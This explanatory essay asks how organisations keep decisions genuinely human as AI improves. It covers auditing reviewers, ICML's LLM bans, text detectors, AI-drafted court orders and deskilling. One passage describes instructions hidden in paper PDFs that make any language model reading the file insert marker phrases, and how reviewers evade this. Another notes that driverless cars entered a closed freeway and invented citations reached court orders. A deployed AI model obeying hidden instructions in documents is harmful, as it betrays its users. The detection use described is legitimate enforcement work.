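Auditors depend on their clients for fees, so the contract should let them choose the files and report an unfavourable result. Regulators visit rarely but can compel an answer. US clinical laboratories, for example, face sanctions if they don't analyse test samples whose results are known to the organisation that sends them but not to the laboratory. Laboratories can usually recognise these samples, so the rules forbid analysing them more often than patients' samples or sending them to another laboratory. An affected person can't calculate a catch rate from one case, but may be the only one who knows that the income figure in their file is wrong.

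All of them except the affected person also need a record of which cases reached a reviewer. Yorke points out that oversight depends partly on which cases reach reviewers, and not only on appointing competent ones. An 80% catch rate among the files people read doesn't help an applicant whose file was refused automatically. For each case, the record should include the recommendation, the version of the system, the evidence on the reviewer's screen, and whether the reviewer saw the recommendation before or after deciding. The software should create the record as the case is handled, because a manager who writes it after a complaint already knows what it needs to contain.

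### The cost to reviewers

The same records amount to close surveillance of the reviewers. An employer could also record their screens, count their keystrokes and track their eye movements. That might distinguish reading from staring at the page, but it would be a severe intrusion for a small gain, because an officer may read every line without thinking about it. Data protection law in Europe covers employees' data as well as applicants', so an employer has to justify collecting it. Surveillance can also damage the judgment it is supposed to protect, since officers who know that a manager sees every override may decide it is safer to agree with the system.

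Seeded cases are less intrusive, because the office learns from the result and needs to know little about how the officer reached it. The office can report results for the whole team, give individual results only to the officer concerned, and delete detailed logs once the time for appeals has passed. Complete anonymity would go too far, since it would protect an officer who approves everything without reading it. The office could let an auditor identify an officer when there is a clear pattern, such as several hundred files without an override. The auditor would then read some of that officer's files before drawing any conclusion.

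### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the housing office demands an override rate of 5.9%, an officer can meet it by reversing files at random, which does more harm than approving them all. Every other measure has a similar weakness.

| Measure | How people can game it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
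| Time on the case | Leave the file open while doing something else | Compare times for simple and complicated files |
| Documents opened | Click through every page | Ask about the page that settled the case |
| Written reasons | Paste in old text or have AI write it | Discuss the case without the note |
| Override rate | Reverse cases where nobody will complain | Reread a random sample of overrides |
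| Agreement between officers | Confer, or both follow the system | Hide the recommendation and the other decision |
| Interviews | Rehearse the answers | Choose the files without notice |
| Catch rate on seeded cases | Learn to recognise tests, or reverse anything odd | Compare with overrides of real cases, and count false alarms |

Managers can game the measures too. A team that reports its own catch rate can plant easier cases next time, or decide that a disputed recommendation wasn't wrong. This is another reason for someone outside the team to write the cases and set the correct answers in advance.

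Using several measures together helps because faking them all consistently is difficult. For example, an officer who inflates the override rate with random reversals also raises the false-alarm rate. When figures are unusual, managers should read some files and talk to the officer rather than automatically giving a bonus or warning.

### A minimum set of evidence

No test of good oversight is generally accepted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even Sterz and colleagues' framework did not empirically validate a universal test. The following lists are therefore a practical proposal, based on what each kind of evidence can show and what it takes to collect.

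A small housing association with two officers and 30 applications a month will see only one or two wrong recommendations a month if its system is as accurate as the housing office's. Monthly override rates would mean nothing, and the officers would soon recognise a hidden test. It should at least:

- record the recommendation, the decision, who made it, and the fact that settled it for every case;
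- compare the year's overrides with the number of mistakes it would expect, about 18;
- once a year, give each officer 20 old files with known answers, half of them with wrong recommendations;
- have someone from another organisation decide 20 recent cases without seeing the recommendations, then discuss any differences with the officers.

The officers will know that the 20 old files are a test, so the results will show whether they can catch mistakes but not whether they usually do. Still, an officer who catches only two of the ten mistakes needs help before reviewing anyone's application.

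An organisation that handles 1,000 cases a week can measure what its reviewers do in ordinary work. Every three months it should:

- account for all cases, including those that no person reviewed;
- have experienced officers decide 200 random cases without seeing the recommendations, to estimate how often the system is wrong;
- plant at least 40 seeded cases and reread 100 overrides;
- report the catch rate and false-alarm rate with their margins of error, separately for approvals and refusals.

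At 12 minutes a case, this takes 68 hours a quarter, plus the time to write the seeded cases. The reviewers work about 2,600 hours in that period, so the checking adds less than 3%. Once a year, an outside auditor should plant a separate set of cases that nobody in the organisation has seen. If reviewers do much worse on those than on the internal ones, the organisation should publish the auditor's figure.

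## Checking that a person worked without AI

Some promises go further than genuine review of a recommendation and commit a person to reaching a judgment with no AI help at all, as Colorado's rules require when a rejected applicant asks for a human review. This is harder to verify, because the organisation doesn't control the AI that the person might use. A housing officer can photograph a file, ask a chatbot on a private phone what to decide, and retype the answer. The office's log will show that the officer had the file open, and the note may be better argued than the officer's usual ones. Seeded cases don't help, since the office can't plant a wrong recommendation in a chatbot it doesn't know about.

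Most of the evidence comes from scientific peer review, where researchers read each other's papers and advise a conference or journal which ones to publish. They usually work alone, unpaid and on their own computers.

### ICML's two policies

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each main-track reviewer one of two policies. Policy A banned language models at every stage, except those inside tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper, look for related work and polish their own wording, but not to produce a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, or a draft review.

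The organisers chose two rules because past reviewers were divided in a survey that drew only 74 replies. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, report that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred the ban and about 30% the permissive rule. About 40% said that they would struggle without AI help in writing, and might stop reviewing. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own paper if they were willing to review under it themselves.

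To catch people who broke the ban, the organisers added text to each paper's PDF, hidden from human readers, instructing any language model given the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person then read every flagged review, in case its writer had merely noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

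*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method caught 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews and dismissed 51 reviewers it had caught in more than half of their reviews. The conference also requires each paper to have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer. Of the 506 people caught, 398 held that role, and the conference rejected the 497 papers they represented. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

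An unflagged review is much weaker evidence. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the trick was easy to get round and that people knew about it for almost the whole review period. It mainly caught reviewers who uploaded the paper and pasted in the answer. Kim, Deng and colleagues later ran an anonymous survey that excluded everyone the conference had caught (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Of 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 165, or 22.5%, admitted using a language model. The 506 reviewers who were caught made up about 5% of all those under the ban, so if the respondents were typical, the hidden instructions found fewer than one in five of those who broke it. Some respondents may also have used a language model without admitting it.

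The ban did change behaviour, though. Under Policy B, 91.5% of respondents reported using a model. Reviewers had a say in which policy they followed, which explains part of the difference between the policies, but the most common reason reviewers gave for avoiding AI was that the rules forbade it. Policy B was no easier to enforce, since 36.5% of the reviewers under it reported using a model in at least one way it prohibited.

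Kim and colleagues also tested whether the ban affected the conference's decisions by randomly moving 1,686 papers from Policy B to Policy A. The conference accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the papers that stayed, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer. These results are evidence about the rule more than about AI, because the ban made only a modest difference to how reviews were written. When reviewers were assigned to a policy at random, a commercial detector called Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under Policy B. With a gap that small, the experiment can't show what would happen if everybody obeyed, but it gives a conference little reason to expect better decisions from a ban. Submitters still insisted on Policy A for 29% of main-track papers, and wanting to keep unpublished work out of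 a chatbot is a reason for a ban even if it doesn't change which papers are accepted.

### What a detector's flag means

Text detectors estimate from the wording whether a model wrote something. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 reviews, 10% of them written with AI, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the rest. It flags 90 reviews written with AI and 18 written without it, so one flag in six is wrong. With the same detector, the share of wrong flags depends heavily on how many reviews were written with AI.

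| Reviews written with AI | Guilty reviewers flagged | Innocent reviewers flagged | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 10 | 2% |

The conference can't estimate how likely it is that a flagged reviewer cheated without knowing how many reviewers cheat, and it bought the detector to find that out.

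The best detectors now flag far fewer than 2% of human texts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the detector Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. At that rate, the conference in the example would probably accuse nobody falsely. But Pangram missed much of the text written by some models. When 23 models rewrote human abstracts, it classified 6.5% of GPT-5's versions as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. If all 100 offending reviewers used a model like Muse-Glimmer, the detector would catch about 20 of them.

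Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although the same method had caught more than 99% for the previous model. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged one human author in eight. General-purpose models may be better detectors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that their false-positive rates are near zero, though higher on newer text, and that one of them costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

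A detector that rarely flags purely human writing may still flag human writing that AI has edited. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts. Neither flagged any from 2013 to 2015. After a model had improved the prose of human abstracts, the two flagged between 38% and 80% of them. But when the researchers ran AI-written versions through software that disguises such text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%. A researcher who tidies their English with AI is therefore more likely to be accused than one who has AI write everything and then disguises it. The researchers asked the model for more than grammar corrections, so the figures for minor edits may be lower.

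*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) finds the same problem in peer reviews. Detectors classed many human reviews as AI-written after a model had only polished them, so they can't enforce a rule like Policy B. A total ban might be easier to enforce because a conference could also punish reviews that a detector labels "mixed", but this risks more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) shows that, on essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram makes many more false accusations when "mixed" counts as AI use. GPTZero makes only slightly more, unless its less confident verdicts also count, in which case its false accusations increase about tenfold.

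Conferences still act on detector results. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, screened one category of papers with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

### Two court orders that skipped review

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out mistakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquotations of state law, references to people who were not in the case, and invented quotations. The committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, asked both judges what had happened.

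Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, had banned generative AI from legal research and drafting, but only by word of mouth. An intern used ChatGPT for research anyway and told nobody, which also broke the rules of the intern's law school. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. Both judges wrote in letters that the court had issued an early draft that skipped the usual levels of review. Wingate (2025) called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". Neither judge said in his letter that he had read the draft before the court issued it.

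Judge Neals (2025) put the ban in writing and strengthened the review process. A written ban leaves less room for misunderstanding, but the intern had already ignored two bans. Judge Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of each case the draft cites. Checking the citations would expose a nonexistent case whether a chatbot or a clerk had made it up, so nobody has to establish who or what wrote the draft.

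Both judges also mention that their citation-checking software contains AI. A "no AI" rule therefore needs a list of permitted tools, as ICML found with search engines, or careful people will break it without knowing.

The courts learned about the AI in these orders only because it had made mistakes. If a clerk had submitted an accurate AI draft, even a full review would probably not have revealed the AI use. As models make fewer errors, courts will discover AI use this way less often, and a judge will have less reason to assume that an error-free draft is a clerk's own work.

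### Rooms, signatures and other methods

| Method | What it can show | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Text detector | A model probably produced the wording | Disguise the text or use a model the detector handles badly |
| Hidden instruction | Someone gave this document to a model | Photograph the page, or delete the planted phrases |
| Supervised room and device | The person had no AI while there | Consult AI beforehand |
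| Signed statement | The person knew the rule and claims to have followed it | Lie |
| Oral explanation | The person understands the case | Learn the case from AI |

Hidden instructions give the strongest evidence against an individual, but they may not work for long. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), the research behind ICML's method, found that an invented citation appeared in 98.6% of AI reviews on average, and that over 94% of marked reviews kept their marker after another model paraphrased them. When ICML later tested its own version, the success rate was "over 80%" for most models. Several respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey said the technique was already obsolete because reviewers and newer models can avoid it.

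A supervised room is the only method in the table that prevents AI use. The housing office could have two officers decide the 60 weekly refusals for unsuitability in a room without phones, at computers that open only the case files. ICML could hardly do that for nearly 18,000 volunteers around the world. As a compromise, some survey respondents suggested that the conference supply a language model and record how reviewers use it. The record would be useful but would not include what people asked a different model at home.

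ICML's reviewers had all agreed to their rule, and hundreds broke it, so a signature is poor evidence of what someone did. A signature does make a penalty fairer, because the signer can't claim ignorance of the rule. If Neals had required a signed statement with every draft, the intern would have had to disclose the research or lie about it. Some conferences now rely on disclosure instead of a ban. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without saying so. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that a conference on fairness and accountability in computing would lift its ban on AI-written text for authors who disclose substantive use and take full responsibility for the work.

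### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer tries to keep AI out. Its organisers worry instead that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and that an audience gains little from a speaker who can't answer basic questions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* therefore allows authors and reviewers to use language models, expects them to disclose it, and requires a video in which an author explains each paper.

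According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. The video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one listed author presenting. Authors may use AI to help with the slides and editing, but not to give the talk. The presenter has to explain why the problem matters, the main ideas of the proof, and the difficulties. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

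STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions for 2027. Watching every 25-minute video once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 program committee members. That is manageable, particularly if they watch only when they suspect that the authors don't understand their paper.

A recording is a weaker test than a conversation. An author can read out a script that a model wrote, record twenty takes, or leave the talk to the one colleague who understands the proof. Live questions are harder to prepare for, especially if they change the problem, for example by asking what would fail without a certain assumption. Spoken tests also favour confident and fluent people, so the questioner should mark the content, not the delivery, and allow time to think. STOC calls its new rules experiments and has not yet shown that its videos work.

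Even a good oral test can't show where an idea came from, because an author could have got the whole proof from a model and then studied it for a month. STOC doesn't object to that author, who can teach the result to others and answer for its mistakes. But passing such a test wouldn't prove that someone had kept a promise to work without AI.

### When a ban is worth its cost

The housing office needs to enforce a ban on AI when experienced officers decide its 200 sample files to measure how often the system is wrong. If the officers secretly consult a similar model, they will tend to repeat the system's mistakes, and the system will look more accurate than it is. The office also needs to enforce the ban when an officer gives a second opinion on an applicant whom a machine has already refused, and when it tests whether officers could still do the work if the system failed. These tasks all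 require a judgment independent of AI, so even a well-informed answer from AI would defeat the purpose. The 200 files take 40 hours every three months, which is little enough for officers to decide them in a supervised room.

A ban on AI may also be justified when the people concerned have a right to refuse its use, as with authors who don't want a model to read their unpublished work. The ban then protects them even if it doesn't affect the quality of the decision. The organisation should admit that it can't detect most violations, so that people know its promise of "no AI" rests mostly on trust.

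For most reserved decisions, the office needs an officer who knows the case and can answer for the outcome. Banning AI would deprive the officers who obeyed of help with translating a letter or finding a payslip, while others used AI on their phones. The office would do better to let officers use approved tools and then question them about a few randomly chosen recent refusals. An officer who can't explain why a family was unsuitable, or what evidence would have changed the answer, has not made the decision properly, even if they used no AI.

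## Revising the rule as AI systems and human skills change

A housing office can reserve the right decisions, hire enough reviewers and test them, and still find a few years later that people decide very little, even though nobody repealed the rule. The AI system improves, so reviewers find fewer mistakes and their salaries become harder to justify. Officers who rarely decide a case unaided may get worse at it. Applications rise without an increase in the budget. The office therefore has to ask from time to time whether to keep, narrow or end the rule.

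### Five mistakes a week instead of 50

Suppose a new version of the system gets only 5 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, while the reviewers still have a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without review | 50 | 5 |
| Mistakes reviewers remove | 40 | 4 |
| Mistakes reviewers add | 19 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 29 | 21 |

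Review used to prevent a net 21 mistakes a week, and now it adds a net 16. Reviewers catch 4 of the 5 mistakes, so review adds errors overall if they wrongly reverse more than 4 of the 995 correct recommendations, a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. If they caught all 5, the limit would be about 0.5%.

Reviewers could become more reluctant to override recommendations. With the same ability as before (a d′ of 2.9), they would do best to override only when the evidence is at least 199 times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. They would then catch about 35% of the mistakes and almost never reverse a correct recommendation. On balance, 200 hours of reading a week would prevent little more than one mistake.

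The office may do better to narrow the rule so that people review only recommended refusals. Suppose three of the five mistakes are among the 300 recommended refusals, and the office still counts a wrongful refusal as five units of harm and a wrongful approval as one. Reviewing the refusals prevents 2.4 wrongful refusals a week (12 units) and adds about 6 wrongful approvals (6 units), so it reduces harm even though it increases the total number of mistakes. Reviewing the 700 recommended approvals is not worthwhile, because reviewers would turn about 14 correct approvals into refusals to catch at most two mistakes.

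The office also needs good evidence that the system has improved. One mistake in a blind sample of 200 files is consistent with anything from 1 to 28 mistakes a week. Four such samples, taken quarterly and containing four mistakes in total, narrow the range to between 2 and 13, provided the supplier hasn't changed the model between samples. Ghanem recommends measuring again, after every change of model or supplier, how far a checker misses the same mistakes as the system. The office needs to measure the error rate again then too.

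The better system weakens only the accuracy argument for reserving these decisions for people. There is still no agreed standard for "unsuitable as a tenant", and the system still isn't accountable for an eviction, so the office's other reasons still apply.

### Doctors on the days without AI

An office that hands decisions to a machine can take them back only if its officers can still make them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use software that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared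 examinations done without it in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. The 95% interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no better than their rate before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance.

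This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, and other things changed too. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have caused the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call the result "a contested first signal" and point out that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly.

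The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large drops at the centres that had done best.

A Norwegian trial has since followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between the first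 and last figures almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. They found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the data are still compatible with a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software has gone.

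van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a milder reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust software to spot growths may search each image less closely and pay more attention to other parts of the job. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to this and other letters, say that they designed their study to generate hypotheses. Whether the doctors lost skill or only concentration makes little difference to a patient whose adenoma they missed. It matters to an organisation planning for a failure, because people may recover their concentration within weeks but need retraining to recover a skill.

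Relying on automation for longer may erode skills more. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Accountants' work is more like a housing officer's than performing colonoscopies is, but the study covered only one group and the software was not AI.

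Newcomers face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people took a short test and then worked on fraction problems, and about half could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 11. On three final problems without help, those who had been able to use the AI solved 71% and the others 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, although participants chose how to use it. The session took about 15 minutes, so the participants had probably missed some practice rather than lost an old ability. A trainee officer who starts every file from the system's recommendation would miss years of practice.

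### Why practice has to be scheduled

An officer usually has no reason to ignore a recommendation that is nearly always right. As the system improves, the officer has to take over less often, but in harder cases and with less preparation. Ghanem, who takes this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, concludes that an organisation has to schedule practice rather than expect the work to provide it.

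Airlines have had to deal with fading manual flying skills for decades. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US aviation regulator, makes every pilot responsible for "being fully capable of manually flying the aircraft". It recognises that a licensed pilot can still be out of practice, and advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on normal flights so that pilots stay proficient.

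Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A housing officer should therefore practise the whole job, including noticing a missing payslip and phoning the applicant, not just adding up income.

To measure how often the system is wrong, the office already needs people to decide 200 files a quarter without seeing its recommendations. Sharing these files among all seven reviewers can also give them practice. If their skills have slipped, though, their answers are a poor standard for judging the system. Two reviewers should therefore decide each file separately, and a third should settle any disagreement and explain the answer to both. The first two readings take 80 hours a quarter, or a little under an hour a week for each reviewer.

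Nobody knows whether that is enough. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The office has to measure unaided skill directly, because good results with AI don't show how well people work without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who had used AI help did worse without it than their assisted scores suggested. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and audit performance separately with and without it.

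### Cost, speed and rivals

Suppose an officer's time costs £30 an hour and an AI recommendation costs a few pence. A 12-minute review then costs £6, which is nearly the whole cost of the decision, and every fall in the price of AI makes that more obvious to whoever sets the budget. Faster AI also makes the review more conspicuous. Ghanem describes how an approval step looks like a bottleneck once the machine can act in seconds, so people move from approving each action to monitoring a stream of them, and then to reading a summary afterwards.

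A growing caseload can make the rule ineffective even if nobody decides to change it. If applications rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a week, the seven officers have 8.4 minutes for each file instead of 12, while the policy still requires a person to decide. If the rule includes the minimum review time, managers can't cut reviews below it without asking the council to change the rule.

Competition can also make it hard for private firms to keep decisions human. If one letting agent uses software to answer applicants within a minute and another has a person answer in two days, good tenants will often have signed with the first before the second replies. The second agent can keep its promise that a person will decide only if enough customers value it, or if the law requires the same of both agents. Legislatures can give way too, as the UK did in 2025 when it relaxed its rules on automated decisions.

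Such pressure sometimes has a good reason behind it, even though it is not evidence that a rule is wrong. Waiting two days is a hardship for someone who needs a home, and the office should take that into account when it reviews the rule.

### Driving without a driver

People have given up control to driverless taxis based on measured results. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This evidence is useful because everyone agrees that injuries are bad, and the cars' record can be compared with that of human drivers. Few reserved decisions come with such good evidence, and a housing office, for example, seldom learns whom it has wrongly refused.

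On 11 November 2026 California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, so these events would not have changed the 82%. An average over so many miles can hide a rare situation that the software handles badly, and cars with the same software can all make the same mistake.

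The ban could cause injuries if passengers now drive themselves and Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways, though a total for all roads doesn't show that it does. But California banned the service only on the kind of road where the problem arose, and it continued on city streets. The state could act at once because plenty of people can still drive. A housing office that had dismissed its officers could not return decisions about refusals to people so quickly.

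### A procedure for revising the rule

The office should review the rule once a year, and sooner if the supplier changes the model, something goes seriously wrong or the caseload changes by a fifth. The rule should stay in force even if nobody carries out the review.

| What the office examines | Reason to narrow or end the rule | Reason to tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind samples of files | For a year, review has done more harm than good, and no group of applicants would lose protection without it | The system makes more mistakes, overall or for one group |
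| Tests of officers without AI | None alone, but good results make it safer to hand decisions over | Officers' unaided accuracy is falling |
| Appeals | Few succeed, and blind samples confirm that wrongly refused people are rare | Several succeed for the same reason |
| The purpose of the rule | The council has replaced a judgment with a published definition | The system now influences a graver outcome |
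| Workload | None, if the only problem is a shortage of staff | Review time has fallen below the minimum |

Accuracy figures can justify loosening a rule only if accuracy was the reason for it, so the office should write down the reason when it makes the rule. Otherwise, a manager who wants to automate evictions can cite the system's excellent record on incomes.

The council should decide, because it made the promise to the public. Ghanem would give such decisions to a named person independent of the team that builds or runs the system, and would record that person's name with each extension of the machine's authority. In the housing office, that person could prepare the case and the councillors could vote on it. The supplier should provide data but have no vote, and reviewers and tenants should be able to give evidence.

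If the council loosens the rule, it should do so in stages. The office might automate one kind of refusal for three months, keep the officers on other work, and have them read a random sample of the letters. If the system then fails, the office needs a plan for putting people back in charge:

1. Stop automatic letters and hold every decision that has not gone out.
2. Have officers decide the urgent cases first, such as families who will lose their home that week.
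3. Use the records to find everyone the fault may have affected, and reopen those cases without waiting for appeals.
4. Let the system resume only after a fresh blind sample shows that the supplier has fixed the fault.

This takes staff. With only two reviewers left, the queue would grow by 700 files a week. Before the office cuts posts, it should arrange to borrow trained people from other departments or a neighbouring council, and rehearse by working one day each quarter with the system off.

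### Entrenched mistakes and lost ability

Reserving a decision for people can lock in worse results. If the office kept reviewing everything after the system improved, it would make about 16 extra mistakes a week, or more than 800 a year, and a family wrongly refused a home is no better off because a person made the decision. Adam-Prassl concludes that the European right to a human decision has failed in its aims, which supports this objection. Officers whose jobs depend on the rule also have an interest in defending it.

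However, a council can repeal a rule in an evening, but it can't train seven officers that quickly. Losing the officers' skills also matters outside emergencies. Once nobody in the office can decide a file unaided, nobody can establish the right answers for the blind samples, and the office can no longer tell whether the system is still accurate.

An office can let a skill go if something else covers the cases in which people would have needed it. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of the complications. Margondai and colleagues add that, across dozens of classroom studies,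 pupils who used calculators became better at solving problems. Housing officers, for example, don't need to remember how to add up a year of payslips by hand, but they still need to be able to tell whether the total makes sense.

The risk that officers will lose their skills is therefore a good reason to keep them in practice, but not to have them review every file. If the office reserved a decision only for the sake of accuracy, it can hand the routine cases to the AI system and keep the 80 hours of unaided work each quarter, adding more if officers' results start to get worse. If it reserved a decision for another reason, the council should vote at each review on whether that reason still justifies the extra mistakes.
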